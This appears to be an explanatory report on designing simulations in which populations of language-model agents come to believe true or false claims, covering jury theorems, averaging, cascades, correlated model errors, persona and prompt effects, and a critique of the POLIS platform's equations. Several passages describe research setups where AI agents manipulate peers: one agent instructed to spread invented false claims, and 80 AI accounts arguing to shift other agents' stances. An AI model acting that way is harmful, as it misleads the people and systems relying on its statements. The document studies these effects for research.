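# Simulating how populations of language-model agents come to believe true or false claims under different governance rules

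## What these simulations do and the theory behind them

A belief simulation with language-model agents is an artificial society in which a language model plays every member. Researchers give the members some information about a question that has a right answer, show them some of the others' opinions, and record over many rounds which answer the population settles on. The usual aim is to compare different rules for how much each member's opinion counts and what members get to see.

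*Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a society of this kind, run on a platform called POLIS. A hundred agents follow a contest between two lines of research, quantum physics and neuromorphic physics. The researchers arbitrarily chose quantum physics as the line that deserves support, but they do not tell the agents. Seventy agents start out supporting neuromorphic physics and thirty support quantum physics. Each round, every agent reads an imprecise figure for each line's progress and, in one version, a public tally of the previous round's votes. It then states which line it supports and how confidently. The program counts the votes, divides research resources accordingly and posts the new tally. After thirty rounds, the researchers see whether the society has come to support quantum physics. They repeat the simulation ten times because chance could affect the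 outcome of any single run.

An agent is a language model that the program calls repeatedly with a role, some information and a request to state or revise a belief. The two lines of research are the claims. The progress figure is the evidence signal, which is noisy information about which claim is true that does not come from other agents' opinions. Those opinions still affect it indirectly here, because votes steer resources and resources speed up progress. The tally is the social signal, which is public information about what other agents support. The governance rule is the procedure that weights and combines the agents' opinions and determines what the agents see next. In the version with the tally, each agent has one vote and the count is public. Another rule might weight votes by stake or track record, or show no tally.

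A run is one complete simulation, from first round to last. In each round, researchers measure each claim's support share, the weighted fraction of the population that backs it. If the true claim's share rises from its initial 30% over the run, the population is self-correcting. If the population's early commitment to the false claim never weakens, the population has locked in. A run with a hundred agents counts as only one observation about the rule, because all the agents react to the same tally.

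### Stand-ins for people, or AI systems in their own right

Researchers build these societies for two purposes, and what counts as a defect depends on the purpose. Some want agents that stand in for people, to test a voting or ranking rule before anyone imposes it on a real forum. Others study the agents as AI systems. Language models already debate, grade and recommend in groups, and what such a group comes to believe matters whether or not people would have believed the same. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They had populations of 13 different models recommend songs and used data on people only as a benchmark.

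If the agents in a simulation defer to a majority far more readily than people do, they are worse stand-ins for people, but a researcher studying groups of AI agents would count that difference as a finding.

One simulation can serve both purposes. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated forum with 200 agents modelled on the stance histories of Reddit users, then added 80 agents that played AI accounts and argued against the initial majority. In the discussion of capitalism, 35% of the human-like agents opposed it at the end, compared with 2% without the AI accounts. This is evidence that one group of language models can change the stances of another. Whether 80 such accounts would sway 200 real Reddit users depends on how closely the agents' responses to argument match those of the users, which the size of the shift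 doesn't measure.

### Condorcet's theorem and the trouble with shared errors

The oldest argument that a crowd should find the truth is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach the correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

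The probability of a correct majority among n voters is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With p at 60%, three voters get the answer right about 65% of the time, eleven about 75%, and 101 about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, so 101 voters should cast about 61 correct votes, give or take five, and a total below 51 is rare. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. A population with a prior bias towards the false claim (a leaning that the model has before it sees any evidence or any peers) can easily start with p below 50%, and counting more of its votes then makes a correct majority less likely.

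Independence is the harder premise to satisfy, and it can fail even if the voters never meet. Shared evidence, methods or language can act as a common cause that pushes many votes the same way. If voters are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and 20% of the time on the fifth, where the evidence is misleading, their average accuracy is still 60%. But a majority vote of 101 such voters gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy is about 80%, and a million voters would do no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a central dilemma for jury theorems. Making the votes independent requires holding the common causes fixed, but in some of the resulting situations most voters are wrong.

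Language models share many causes of error. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on tasks with known answers. When they sampled one model several times, its errors coincided almost completely, with a median correlation of 1.00, estimated on an underlying continuous scale. The correlation between open-weight models from different families still averaged about 0.6. Li and Hai also derive the error rate that remains however many voters are added. In their simplest model, each voter is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.6 this is 37%, only slightly below the 40% for a single voter.

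Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much information a group of voters loses when their errors are correlated. If the right-or-wrong records of k voters have an average correlation of φ, the group carries as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. Nine models from seven families, judging how one sentence bears on another, had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. Answers were scored against the majority label of 100 human annotators, who had disagreed about many of the items, so some of the models' shared errors may be shared readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity is less likely to explain shared errors on legal multiple-choice questions. *Do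 Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed such a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

A hundred agents built from one model and shown identical evidence may hold little more information than one agent. A designer can restore some independence by giving each agent its own noisy draw of the evidence. In the POLIS equations of He, Feng and colleagues, the noise varies by claim and round but not by agent, so as written, every agent receives the same misleading figure when one occurs.

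### Averaging, and who ends up mattering

Unlike Condorcet's voters, who vote once, agents in a simulation revise their beliefs after seeing one another's. Morris DeGroot proposed the standard simple model of this process in 1974. Each agent holds a number, such as the probability it gives to a claim being true. In each round, it replaces that number with a weighted average of the numbers held by the agents it listens to, sometimes including itself. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives agent j, then i's new belief is the sum over j of Tᵢⱼ times j's old belief.

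Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this habit leads a large society to the truth. The agents converge on one shared belief if everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners and beliefs do not cycle forever. The shared belief is an average of their starting beliefs, weighted by each agent's influence. An agent's influence is the sum of its listeners' influence, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener pays to it. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, agent 1 divides its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. Their influence weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so starting beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would converge to 0.66, although their plain average is 0.6.

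Their main result assumes that starting beliefs are independent and correct on average, with errors that never become negligible. Under those assumptions, a growing society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. In a society of a hundred agents and one celebrity, for example, each agent might listen equally to themselves and the celebrity, while the celebrity listens equally to everybody. The celebrity then has about a third of the total influence, because influence is proportional to the number of ties when attention is mutual and evenly divided. The share stays near a third even in a society of a million, so a bad initial guess by the celebrity does about as much damage there.

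The effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of people. It is how many independent, equally weighted opinions would be as accurate as the unequally weighted ones, and it equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. For the hundred people in the celebrity example, it is about 8.5.

A governance rule that rewards stakes or past success deliberately concentrates influence. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether some agents are better informed and whether the rule can identify them, which Golub and Jackson's condition doesn't consider. If the rule picks the wrong agents, their errors can mislead the whole population. Fast consensus isn't evidence that the rule works, because Golub and Jackson found that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy.

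### Cascades: how sensible copying hides information

In DeGroot's model, agents see each other's beliefs. In many other settings, they see only each other's choices, and then even perfectly rational agents can all make the wrong choice. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each of 100 people also receives a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did, as does everyone after. All 100 eat at A, even though the tips together make it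 practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often this happens. In their basic model, the two options are equally likely to be right at the start, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The first person follows her signal. The second follows hers if it agrees with the first choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two choices match, the third person and everyone after her copy them, whatever their own signals. This is called a cascade, and once it starts, people's choices no longer reveal their own information. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third person.

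When each person's signal is right 60% of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. The cascade settles on the correct option about 63% of the time, so a queue of any length does hardly better than its first member. With signals of the same quality, the majority of Condorcet's 101 voters was right 98% of the time because each voter relied only on their own signal.

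A false cascade can last because later people see their predecessors' choices but not their signals. If they could see both, every signal would join the common pool, and a long enough series of contrary signals would reverse the crowd's choice. Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on the information of a few early movers, and a modest amount of new public evidence can break one. In the POLIS run, fresh evidence arrives every round and every agent votes again, so a false majority needs something more than the 1992 mechanism to survive. It could survive if the agents gave the tally more weight than the evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of this theory in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and conclude that watching others can pool information efficiently and can also block learning altogether.

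### What language models add, and what they bring with them

DeGroot's averagers and Banerjee's diners are rule-based agents, whose beliefs change according to an equation the modeller writes down. Language-model agents have no such equation. They can read a report or an opponent's argument in ordinary words, weigh a hedged sentence differently from a flat one, and answer with reasons that other agents then read. He, Feng and colleagues prefer them to numerical update rules for this reason. When a rule-based population ends in error, the modeller can trace the error to a term in the equation. Nobody knows in advance how language-model agents revise their beliefs, so the experimenter has to measure that first.

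In principle, agents that explain their choices should be less prone to cascades, because each explanation passes on some of the agent's private evidence. This moves the population towards the case that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch found safer. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a 2026 position paper, argues instead that capable models write rationales in such an authoritative tone that later agents find it harder to dissent. In its chains of agents reviewing applications, small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The larger models may have copied each other, but models that share the same errors would also agree without reading each other's answers. Hashemi and colleagues, who did compare their populations with agents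 that saw no one else's choices, found that more capable models were less susceptible to herding.

Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt the position it sees most others holding. It differs from the rational copying in the 1992 models, where people follow others only because their choices carry information. Language models may follow a majority even when its choices carry no information. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, visible popularity counts shifted the models' recommendations further from their independent choices, on average, than they had shifted people's choices in the earlier Music Lab study, although the two tasks differed too much for a controlled comparison.

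*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models, unlike DeGroot's agents, do not take in everything that reaches them, because they have limited context and concentrate on the most salient sources. In the paper's model, if attention is narrow enough and almost all agents focus on the same source, the effective sample size stays at eight or below however many agents are added. One source can therefore dominate even when the network diagram shows every agent hearing every other.

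If the model learned the answer in training, a population that converges on the truth may only be recalling it, whatever the governance rule. Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs to reduce that risk, and He, Feng and colleagues chose two research fields whose relative merits are still unsettled. Neither precaution rules out an initial bias toward one answer. Banerjee's diners all chose restaurant A because of a 51% prior in its favor, and agents built from one model are also likely to break ties in the same direction.

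## Choosing the claims and deciding what makes one true

If agents agree that the earth is round, their agreement doesn't help us compare voting rules, because the model could already give that answer before the run began. A designer therefore has to find claims that the agents can't answer from the model's training, and then decide what makes each claim true.

### When the model already knows

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem early, in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. They gave ten agents, played by GPT-3.5, a name, a job, a political leaning and a starting opinion. The agents discussed 15 topics on which the facts are settled, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and gave its own view. A separate language model scored that view from −2 (strong disagreement)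 to +2 (strong agreement). Two agents started at each of the five scores.

The average opinion ended at −1.33 when the claim under discussion was false and at +0.52 when it was true. The agents moved towards the truth in both cases, though they rejected falsehoods more firmly than they endorsed facts. In one test, all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, and the average still fell to −1.3. No agent had started with the opposite view, and the prompt told the agents not to use outside information, so the correction must have come from the model itself. The correction was weaker in the opposite test, where ten agents who began by strongly denying that warming is real moved only from −2 to −1.2.

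Two other conditions gave similar results. In one, agents kept their personas and starting opinions but never spoke to anyone. They were asked for their view ten times, and they also drifted towards the facts. In the other, Chuang and colleagues told agents to dismiss completely any information that contradicted their beliefs. Opinions on the false claims spread out, but their average was still −0.9.

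Such agents are poor stand-ins for people who hold on to a conspiracy theory. They are also a poor test of a governance rule, whether they represent people or AI systems, because a researcher can learn nothing about the rule from a population that would have reached the truth without communicating.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, and GPT-4 gave similar results at the time. Newer models know more, which can make the problem worse. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) tested models on statements, two thirds of them false, and acknowledges that reasoning models may be better at spotting the false ones. A model could then seem unlike people only because it is better informed.

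The easiest safeguard is the silent control that Chuang and colleagues ran, in which the same agents answer the same number of questions about the same claims without any contact. A rule's effect is then measured as the difference from that control. It also helps to interview agents privately before the first round. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), which studies agents whose assigned beliefs conflict with a group norm, first questions each agent alone to confirm that it holds its assigned belief. The paper also found that the choice of subject area and model considerably affected the results, so testing a rule on one pair of claims gives only weak evidence of its general effect.

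### Undecided questions and invented ones

One way to keep the model from answering from memory is to ask a question nobody has settled, as POLIS does with its two lines of research. This let He, Feng and colleagues declare quantum physics the true claim and write that into the equations that produce the evidence.

The model may still be biased towards one claim. Its training data probably contains far more about quantum physics than about neuromorphic physics, and if that biases it towards quantum physics, the society will drift towards the "true" claim under any rule. Swapping the labels in half of the runs would expose this, because under a rule that works, the society should find neuromorphic physics just as often when that is the better line. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) also avoids factual questions, on the grounds that earlier agreement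 on facts probably came from the models' prior knowledge. It uses topics that people debate and labels no position as true, so it can measure whether agents agree but not whether they are right.

If a claim is invented, a model cannot judge it by recalling it from training. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 540 such claims, each stating that a made-up thing belongs to a category. They also built a small simulated web of 1,618 background pages and checked that none mentioned the made-up things. Six agents discussed each claim for ten rounds, searching this simulated web as they went. One of the six had instructions to promote the claim and publish articles supporting it.

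When the experimenters asked ten models about the claims without discussion or web access, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the share of the other five agents that accepted a claim was between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. This looks like the opposite of what Chuang and colleagues saw, probably because the claims differ. Chuang's agents could fall back on what the model knew about the climate, while agents faced with an invented product have little to go on except what they read.

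The models still accepted some invented claims more readily than others. Across four Qwen models, acceptance fell from 97.8% for the most plausible claims to 82.4% for the impossible ones, and it was 98.1% for claims about commerce but 72.4% for claims about mathematics. If the true claim in a simulation sounds likelier than the false one, some of the earlier confound returns. Designers can have the model rate the claims beforehand and pair those it rates equally likely, or again swap which one is true.

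Another difficulty in using these 540 claims to judge a rule is that all of them are false, so a population that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The simulated web also held articles supporting each claim and, at first, nothing about the invented thing from any other source, so agents could reasonably accept the plausible claims, though not the impossible ones. A fair test also needs invented claims that count as true, with evidence that favours them on average. The newly generated songs that Hashemi and colleagues used also prevent models from answering from memory, but no song is the correct choice, and the models' choices are judged against those they make without seeing anyone else's.

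### Random truths and private clues

Another approach is to toss a coin to decide whether claim A or claim B is true, then give each agent a private clue that is right, say, 60% of the time. The agents can't recall the answer from their training, and a bias towards A helps in about half the runs and hurts in the other half. The main advantage is that the designer knows exactly how much information the population holds, and so how well it could have done.

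*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes this standard precise. Its agents try to learn an unknown number, and each receives a private reading that is correct on average. All the readings are equally reliable, so the best estimate is their plain average. The paper defines a learning gap, which is zero only if the agents' eventual consensus equals that average. If a hundred independent readings each miss by about 10, their average misses by only about 1. A population that agrees on a number 8 away from the right one has therefore lost most of the information in its readings.

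Clues of known quality also let a designer work out when a cascade should begin. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), agents choose one after another between two options, and each agent's clue is right with probability q. Let b be the probability that everyone assigns to the first option being right, given the choices so far. A cascade begins when b leaves the range from 1 − q to q. If q is 60%, two early choices of the first option raise b to about 69%, which is enough to start a cascade. The designer can compare this predicted start with the round in which language-model agents actually stop responding to their own clues.

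The clues can be more complex than a biased coin. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that bet on uncertain outcomes, included two signals that together determine the answer but are useless individually, as when the answer depends on whether two coins match. Such signals are useful for testing whether a group can combine scattered information. However, the agents worked out this structure from the prompt's description alone, so capable agents may reason about the puzzle they are in, which people on a forum rarely do.

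The main drawback is that language models do not handle probabilities as the theory assumes. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which models' changes of confidence violated the rules of probability. A population can therefore fall short of the ideal because the governance rule lost information or because each agent misread its own clue. Giving a single agent all hundred clues at once helps distinguish the two. If that agent also gets the answer wrong, the rule isn't the cause. The paper's solution is to update beliefs with a formula instead of the language model, after a second model turns each message into a number. This makes the arithmetic correct but brings back the kind of equation that language-model agents were meant to replace.

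### Quiz questions and the pull of a hidden opinion

Quiz questions with known answers have the advantage that the truth does not depend on any equation of the designer's. They also resemble the work that groups of AI systems are given in practice, where each member already partly knows the answer. That prior knowledge makes quiz questions look like the worst choice given the results of Chuang and colleagues, but for someone studying such groups, removing all of it would remove part of the subject.

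Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied how that half-knowledge changes during a discussion. Three agents built from the same model received a patient's symptoms and assigned probabilities to possible diseases. Over five further rounds, each agent saw one other agent's previous answer and could revise its own. If the agents only averaged their opinions, as in DeGroot's model, none could become more confident in a disease than the most confident agent was at the start. In one run, however, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value.

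To explain this, Pokharel and Dantu add a term to the averaging equation. Write x for an agent's current belief, y for the belief of the agent it listens to, and b for a fixed hidden opinion, which they call an anchor. Then

new x = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x),

where α is the pull of the neighbour and β the pull of the anchor. They estimated all three unknowns from some runs and tried to predict others. For Llama-3.1-70B this worked moderately well, explaining 44% of the variation in the round-to-round changes against about 5% for plain averaging. For Qwen3-32B the anchor added nothing on average, and for gpt-oss-20b it made the predictions worse. Llama's confidence in the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above its starting range in 77% of runs, compared with about a quarter for the other two.

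The anchor is inferred from the answers, which have another possible explanation. Two people who are each 60% sure for independent reasons should both become surer when they learn that they agree. These agents had all read the same symptoms, so they had no such reason to become surer, but a model that treated agreement as new evidence would produce a similar rise in confidence. Under either explanation, a designer cannot neutralise prior knowledge just by assigning balanced starting beliefs, because something in the model may keep pulling opinions in every later round. The designer also cannot count on that pull being towards the truth. The estimated pull β was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's anchors lay much further outside the range of its starting opinions. Llama still ended on the correct disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two.

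A study can use more than one source of truth. Liu and colleagues used numerical signals to test their theory's exact predictions, then checked whether the same broad effects appeared on three established question sets. If a rule helps with random signals but fails on quiz questions, the first explanation to check is the models' prior knowledge.

### How POLIS produces its evidence

In POLIS, quantum physics is in fact the better of the two lines of research because it has a higher baseline speed v (1.0, versus 0.8 for neuromorphic physics) and a higher ceiling M (10, versus 8). Each line has a progress score, π, that starts at zero and changes every round according to the phase the line has reached. In the formulas below, r is the line's share of research resources, which follows its share of support.

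| Phase | Progress so far | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | below 2 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 2 to 5 | (v + 0.8r)(1 − π/M) |
| Saturation | 5 and above | 0.4r(1 − π/M) |

The program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every gain. Agents see the sum of the previous round's π, 0.2 times the line's social signal, and a reading error with a standard deviation of 0.05, but never π itself. The governance rule determines how votes produce the social signal.

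Two calculations, made for this report from the values printed in the POLIS paper, show how much depends on such details. The first concerns the exploration phase, where the average gain is zero, so progress is only accumulated noise. After a full run of 30 rounds, the standard deviation of progress is 0.1 × √30, or about 0.55, and the threshold of 2.0 is more than three and a half times that. The chance that a given line crosses the threshold at any point in the run is below 3 in 10,000, and it would reach one half only after around 900 rounds.

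As printed, the model would almost never leave its first phase. Speed and ceiling enter only later, so both lines would wander at random with no systematic difference between them. By round 30, one would typically lead the other by about 0.6, twelve times the reading error. The agents would therefore see a clear and lasting lead that was unrelated to which claim was true. No governance rule could lead them to the truth except by luck or with help from the language model's own preference for one of the fields.

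Yet the paper's graph of progress passes through exploration, acceleration and saturation within a run. The paper also attributes one result to the true line improving more consistently in the early rounds, which pure noise would not cause. The actual simulation must therefore differ from the printed equations or values. For example, a steady gain of 0.2 per round during exploration would bring a line to the threshold in ten rounds, and a higher starting score would also let it get there. The code is public, and anyone who wants to reuse POLIS should check its exploration step before trusting the table of parameters.

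The second calculation supposes that both lines have reached a progress of 2. If quantum physics has a support share of r, its average gain per round is (1.0 + 0.8r) × 0.8, and that of neuromorphic physics, the inferior line, is (0.8 + 0.8(1 − r)) × 0.75. Quantum physics gains more only if r is above about 32%. In the main experiment it starts with 30%, and at that share it gains 0.99 per round while neuromorphic physics gains 1.02.

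A difference of 0.03 is small compared with the noise. The break-even share falls as progress rises, because the false line is nearer its ceiling, but it jumps in the saturation phase, where the baseline speeds drop out of the formula and only resources drive progress. With both lines at 5, quantum physics needs about 43% of the support to advance faster. If both lines start at 2, there is no noise and nobody changes their mind, then 30% of the support takes quantum physics to 6.6 after 30 rounds, while neuromorphic physics reaches 6.9. With 50%, quantum physics reaches 7.4 and neuromorphic physics 6.6. An agent that judged the two lines perfectly by their visible progress would back the false one in the first society and the true one in the second.

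Where support creates progress, the evidence partly reflects popularity. An initial majority can therefore produce some of the facts that later seem to justify it, and agents who follow those facts aren't conforming in the ordinary sense. In POLIS, popularity also affects the evidence more directly, through the social signal included in each progress figure. He, Feng and colleagues found that their credibility-based rule converged more slowly and erratically when the gap between the two baseline speeds was smaller. One possible reason, based on the equations, is that raising the false line's speed from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the break-even share at a progress of 2 from 32% to 38%.

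In real research, too, money speeds up progress, and a neglected field can look barren because it is neglected. But a rule's score then depends both on how well the agents weigh evidence and on whether they steer resources early enough for good evidence to appear. A control run in which each line's resources stay fixed, whatever the agents say, would measure only how well they weigh evidence. Yu and colleagues ran a comparable check on a feedback loop in their own experiment. In their main experiment, agents that accepted an invented claim published articles supporting it, which other agents could then find. When the experimenters stopped those agents from publishing, acceptance stayed high, so the original promoter's messages and articles were enough to spread the claim.

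## Building the agents: model, persona, starting belief and instructions

After choosing the claims and the evidence, the designer builds the agents that will read that evidence. Papers often don't describe this step. He and colleagues print every constant in the POLIS progress equations but don't give the language model, the sampling temperature or the text of the prompts. Anyone who wants to repeat the study has to look for these in the public code.

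### One model or several

The missing name matters because models can react very differently to the same design. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Changing only the format of the agents' persona changed the cooperation rate by up to 78 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 75 with GPT-5.2, but by no more than 8 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

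Adding more agents does not reduce the effect of a model's quirks. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examined whether simulated populations reproduce known effects from studies of people, and found that success varied with the choice of model and the wording of the prompt, but not significantly with population size or background information.

A small bias in how a model updates its beliefs can also determine the outcome of a whole run. Suppose each round of exchanges moves the population's average belief in a claim by b, regardless of the evidence. If the average starts at m, it will be m + Tb after T rounds, until it reaches certainty. With a drift of only 0.02 per round, a population that starts at 0.30 reaches 0.90 by round 30. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small open models revise a stated probability after reading a peer's, over 73,080 exchanges. When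 Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents using the measured update rules, the populations for four of the eight models became confident of false claims. The largest of the eight has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so these results are little guide to the size of the drift in a newer model, which the designer has to measure.

Using one model throughout keeps the comparison between governance rules simple, because the agents differ only in ways the designer chose. But the agents then share nearly all their errors, and Li and Hai's correlations suggest that mixing model families removes only part of that overlap. A mixed population also introduces a confound if the better-informed models happen to start on the same side of the claim. It seems better to repeat the whole experiment with several models, one at a time. If one rule beats another with all of them, a single model's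 drift is an unlikely explanation. A study of AI systems in their own right should instead use the models, or the mixture of models, that people deploy.

### How much persona to write

Designers often give each agent a long biography. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested whether added detail widens the spread of opinions, using seven models, 100 open-ended questions and five levels of detail. On most models, a single sentence naming an occupation produced most of the gain in spread. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably widen it, and on some models narrowed it. The number of different personas mattered more than the detail in each. When Yao divided twenty personas into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion found in one group were missing from another. Some of that difference is sampling noise, since about 30% were missing even when Yao split answers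 given without any persona.

Discussion removes much of this variety. Personas raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when agents answered alone, but by only 15% when they talked in groups of five. A designer who checks diversity only before the first round may therefore overestimate how much remains in the last.

Yao measured the range of the agents' views, not whether agents hold those views in the same proportions as people do. There is also evidence that personas do not make agents' belief updates more human. For a contest between two factual claims, a short persona that changes how an agent treats evidence is probably more useful than one that gives a hometown and marital status. The POLIS personas do this by varying what He and colleagues call epistemic stability, which is how firmly an agent holds to its view.

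### Starting beliefs, and who refuses to move

All seventy POLIS agents that start with the false claim have moderate stability, as do twenty of the thirty that start with the true one. The other ten have very high stability, and the paper describes them as "anchoring the system around ground truth".

He and colleagues chose this split partly to see whether high-quality agents gain influence over time. But the ten start out right and stay right because the designer gave them the true claim and made them hard to persuade. Nothing in the set-up makes them better at reading evidence.

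The ten stubborn agents could make the population appear to correct itself even if there is no evidence to learn from. Suppose that in every round each of the other agents copies the view of one member of the population picked at random. A tenth of the picks land on a stubborn agent, so on average the false claim loses a tenth of its supporters each round. Its share falls from 70% to 3% in 30 rounds.

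Real agents may not copy in this way. If each adopted the majority view instead, all ninety persuadable agents would back the false claim after one round. Mathematical models of stubborn agents, called zealots in that literature, also reach different results. In *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (2025), stubborn agents on one side bring everyone over to it from any starting point, while in other models they succeed only above a minimum number. In POLIS, support drifted away from the truth despite the ten stubborn agents when agents had equal votes and saw the count. It is still unclear whether the credibility rule did better because it followed the evidence or because it gave influence to agents who never changed their minds.

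A mirror-image population would separate these explanations. It exchanges the two sides while keeping the same claim true:

| Population | False claim, moderate stability | False claim, very high stability | True claim, moderate stability | True claim, very high stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLIS | 70 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Mirror image | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Stubborn core moved | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
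| Balanced | 65 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

If a rule makes the outcome depend on evidence, both the POLIS population and its mirror image should end up supporting the true claim. If the rule only amplifies the most stubborn members, the mirror image will end up supporting the false claim. If it amplifies the starting majority, the POLIS population will end up supporting the false claim and the mirror image the true one. The test is lenient because the true line of research starts with 70% of the resources in the mirror image. According to the printed equations, it would gain about 1.25 per round at a progress of 2, compared with 0.78 for its rival. A rule that still led the society to the false claim would do so despite clear evidence.

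Moving the stubborn core to the false side while leaving true support at 30% makes the test harder. A failure would count less against the rule, because the majority and the stubborn agents would both be pushing toward the false claim, but the difference from the original result would show how much the ten stubborn agents had contributed. The balanced population is the fairest default for comparing rules. Even there, the number of stubborn agents on each side has to be chosen carefully, because once stubborn agents are common enough, most persuadable agents side with the larger stubborn camp, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025).

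He and colleagues report no such run. They vary the share of agents that start with the true claim (30%, 50% and 70%) but not which side has the stubborn agents. Some of their experiments add attackers, but agents that manipulate a signal are a different problem from sincere agents that refuse to change their minds. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) does test both directions. It studies how a committed minority overturns an established convention, and for every pair of words it tries each word in turn as the minority's choice, with 200 runs for every size of minority.

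Every POLIS agent starts with the same confidence, 0.5, but agents restate their confidence each round, and two of the four rules multiply an agent's influence weight by it. The very stable agents' persona might encourage them to report higher confidence. If it does, they gain weight under those two rules but not under equal votes. Logging each group's average confidence would show whether this happens.

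### Memory, temperature and the wording of the request

POLIS agents have a memory and see the previous round's figures, but the paper does not specify how many earlier rounds enter the prompt. An agent that sees only the latest figures can tell which line is ahead, but not which is growing faster. One that also sees its own past votes may repeat them to stay consistent. Ye and colleagues found that, in a simulated social network, memory length changed how strongly agents engaged with others of similar views for three of the four models. Memory layout mattered less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it significantly changed cooperation only for GPT-5.2, by 6 points.

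Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, does little to make identical agents differ. In Yao's experiment, going from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on the range of opinions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that repeating a run at a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. Any moderate value is reasonable, provided it stays the same under every governance rule and there are enough runs to average out the noise.

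The wording of the request can matter far more. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents try to settle on one of two letters. The original prompt told the model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's move. With that prompt, 35% of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player, all 20 did, and they converged about three times as fast. Six other changes, such as to the format of the memory and the pairing of players, left the share between 30% and 55%, too close to tell apart with so few runs. The rebuilt version used a different model from the original, so the size of the effect is known only for that version. Still, someone rebuilding the game could easily make this change by mistake, since most people would address the model as the player.

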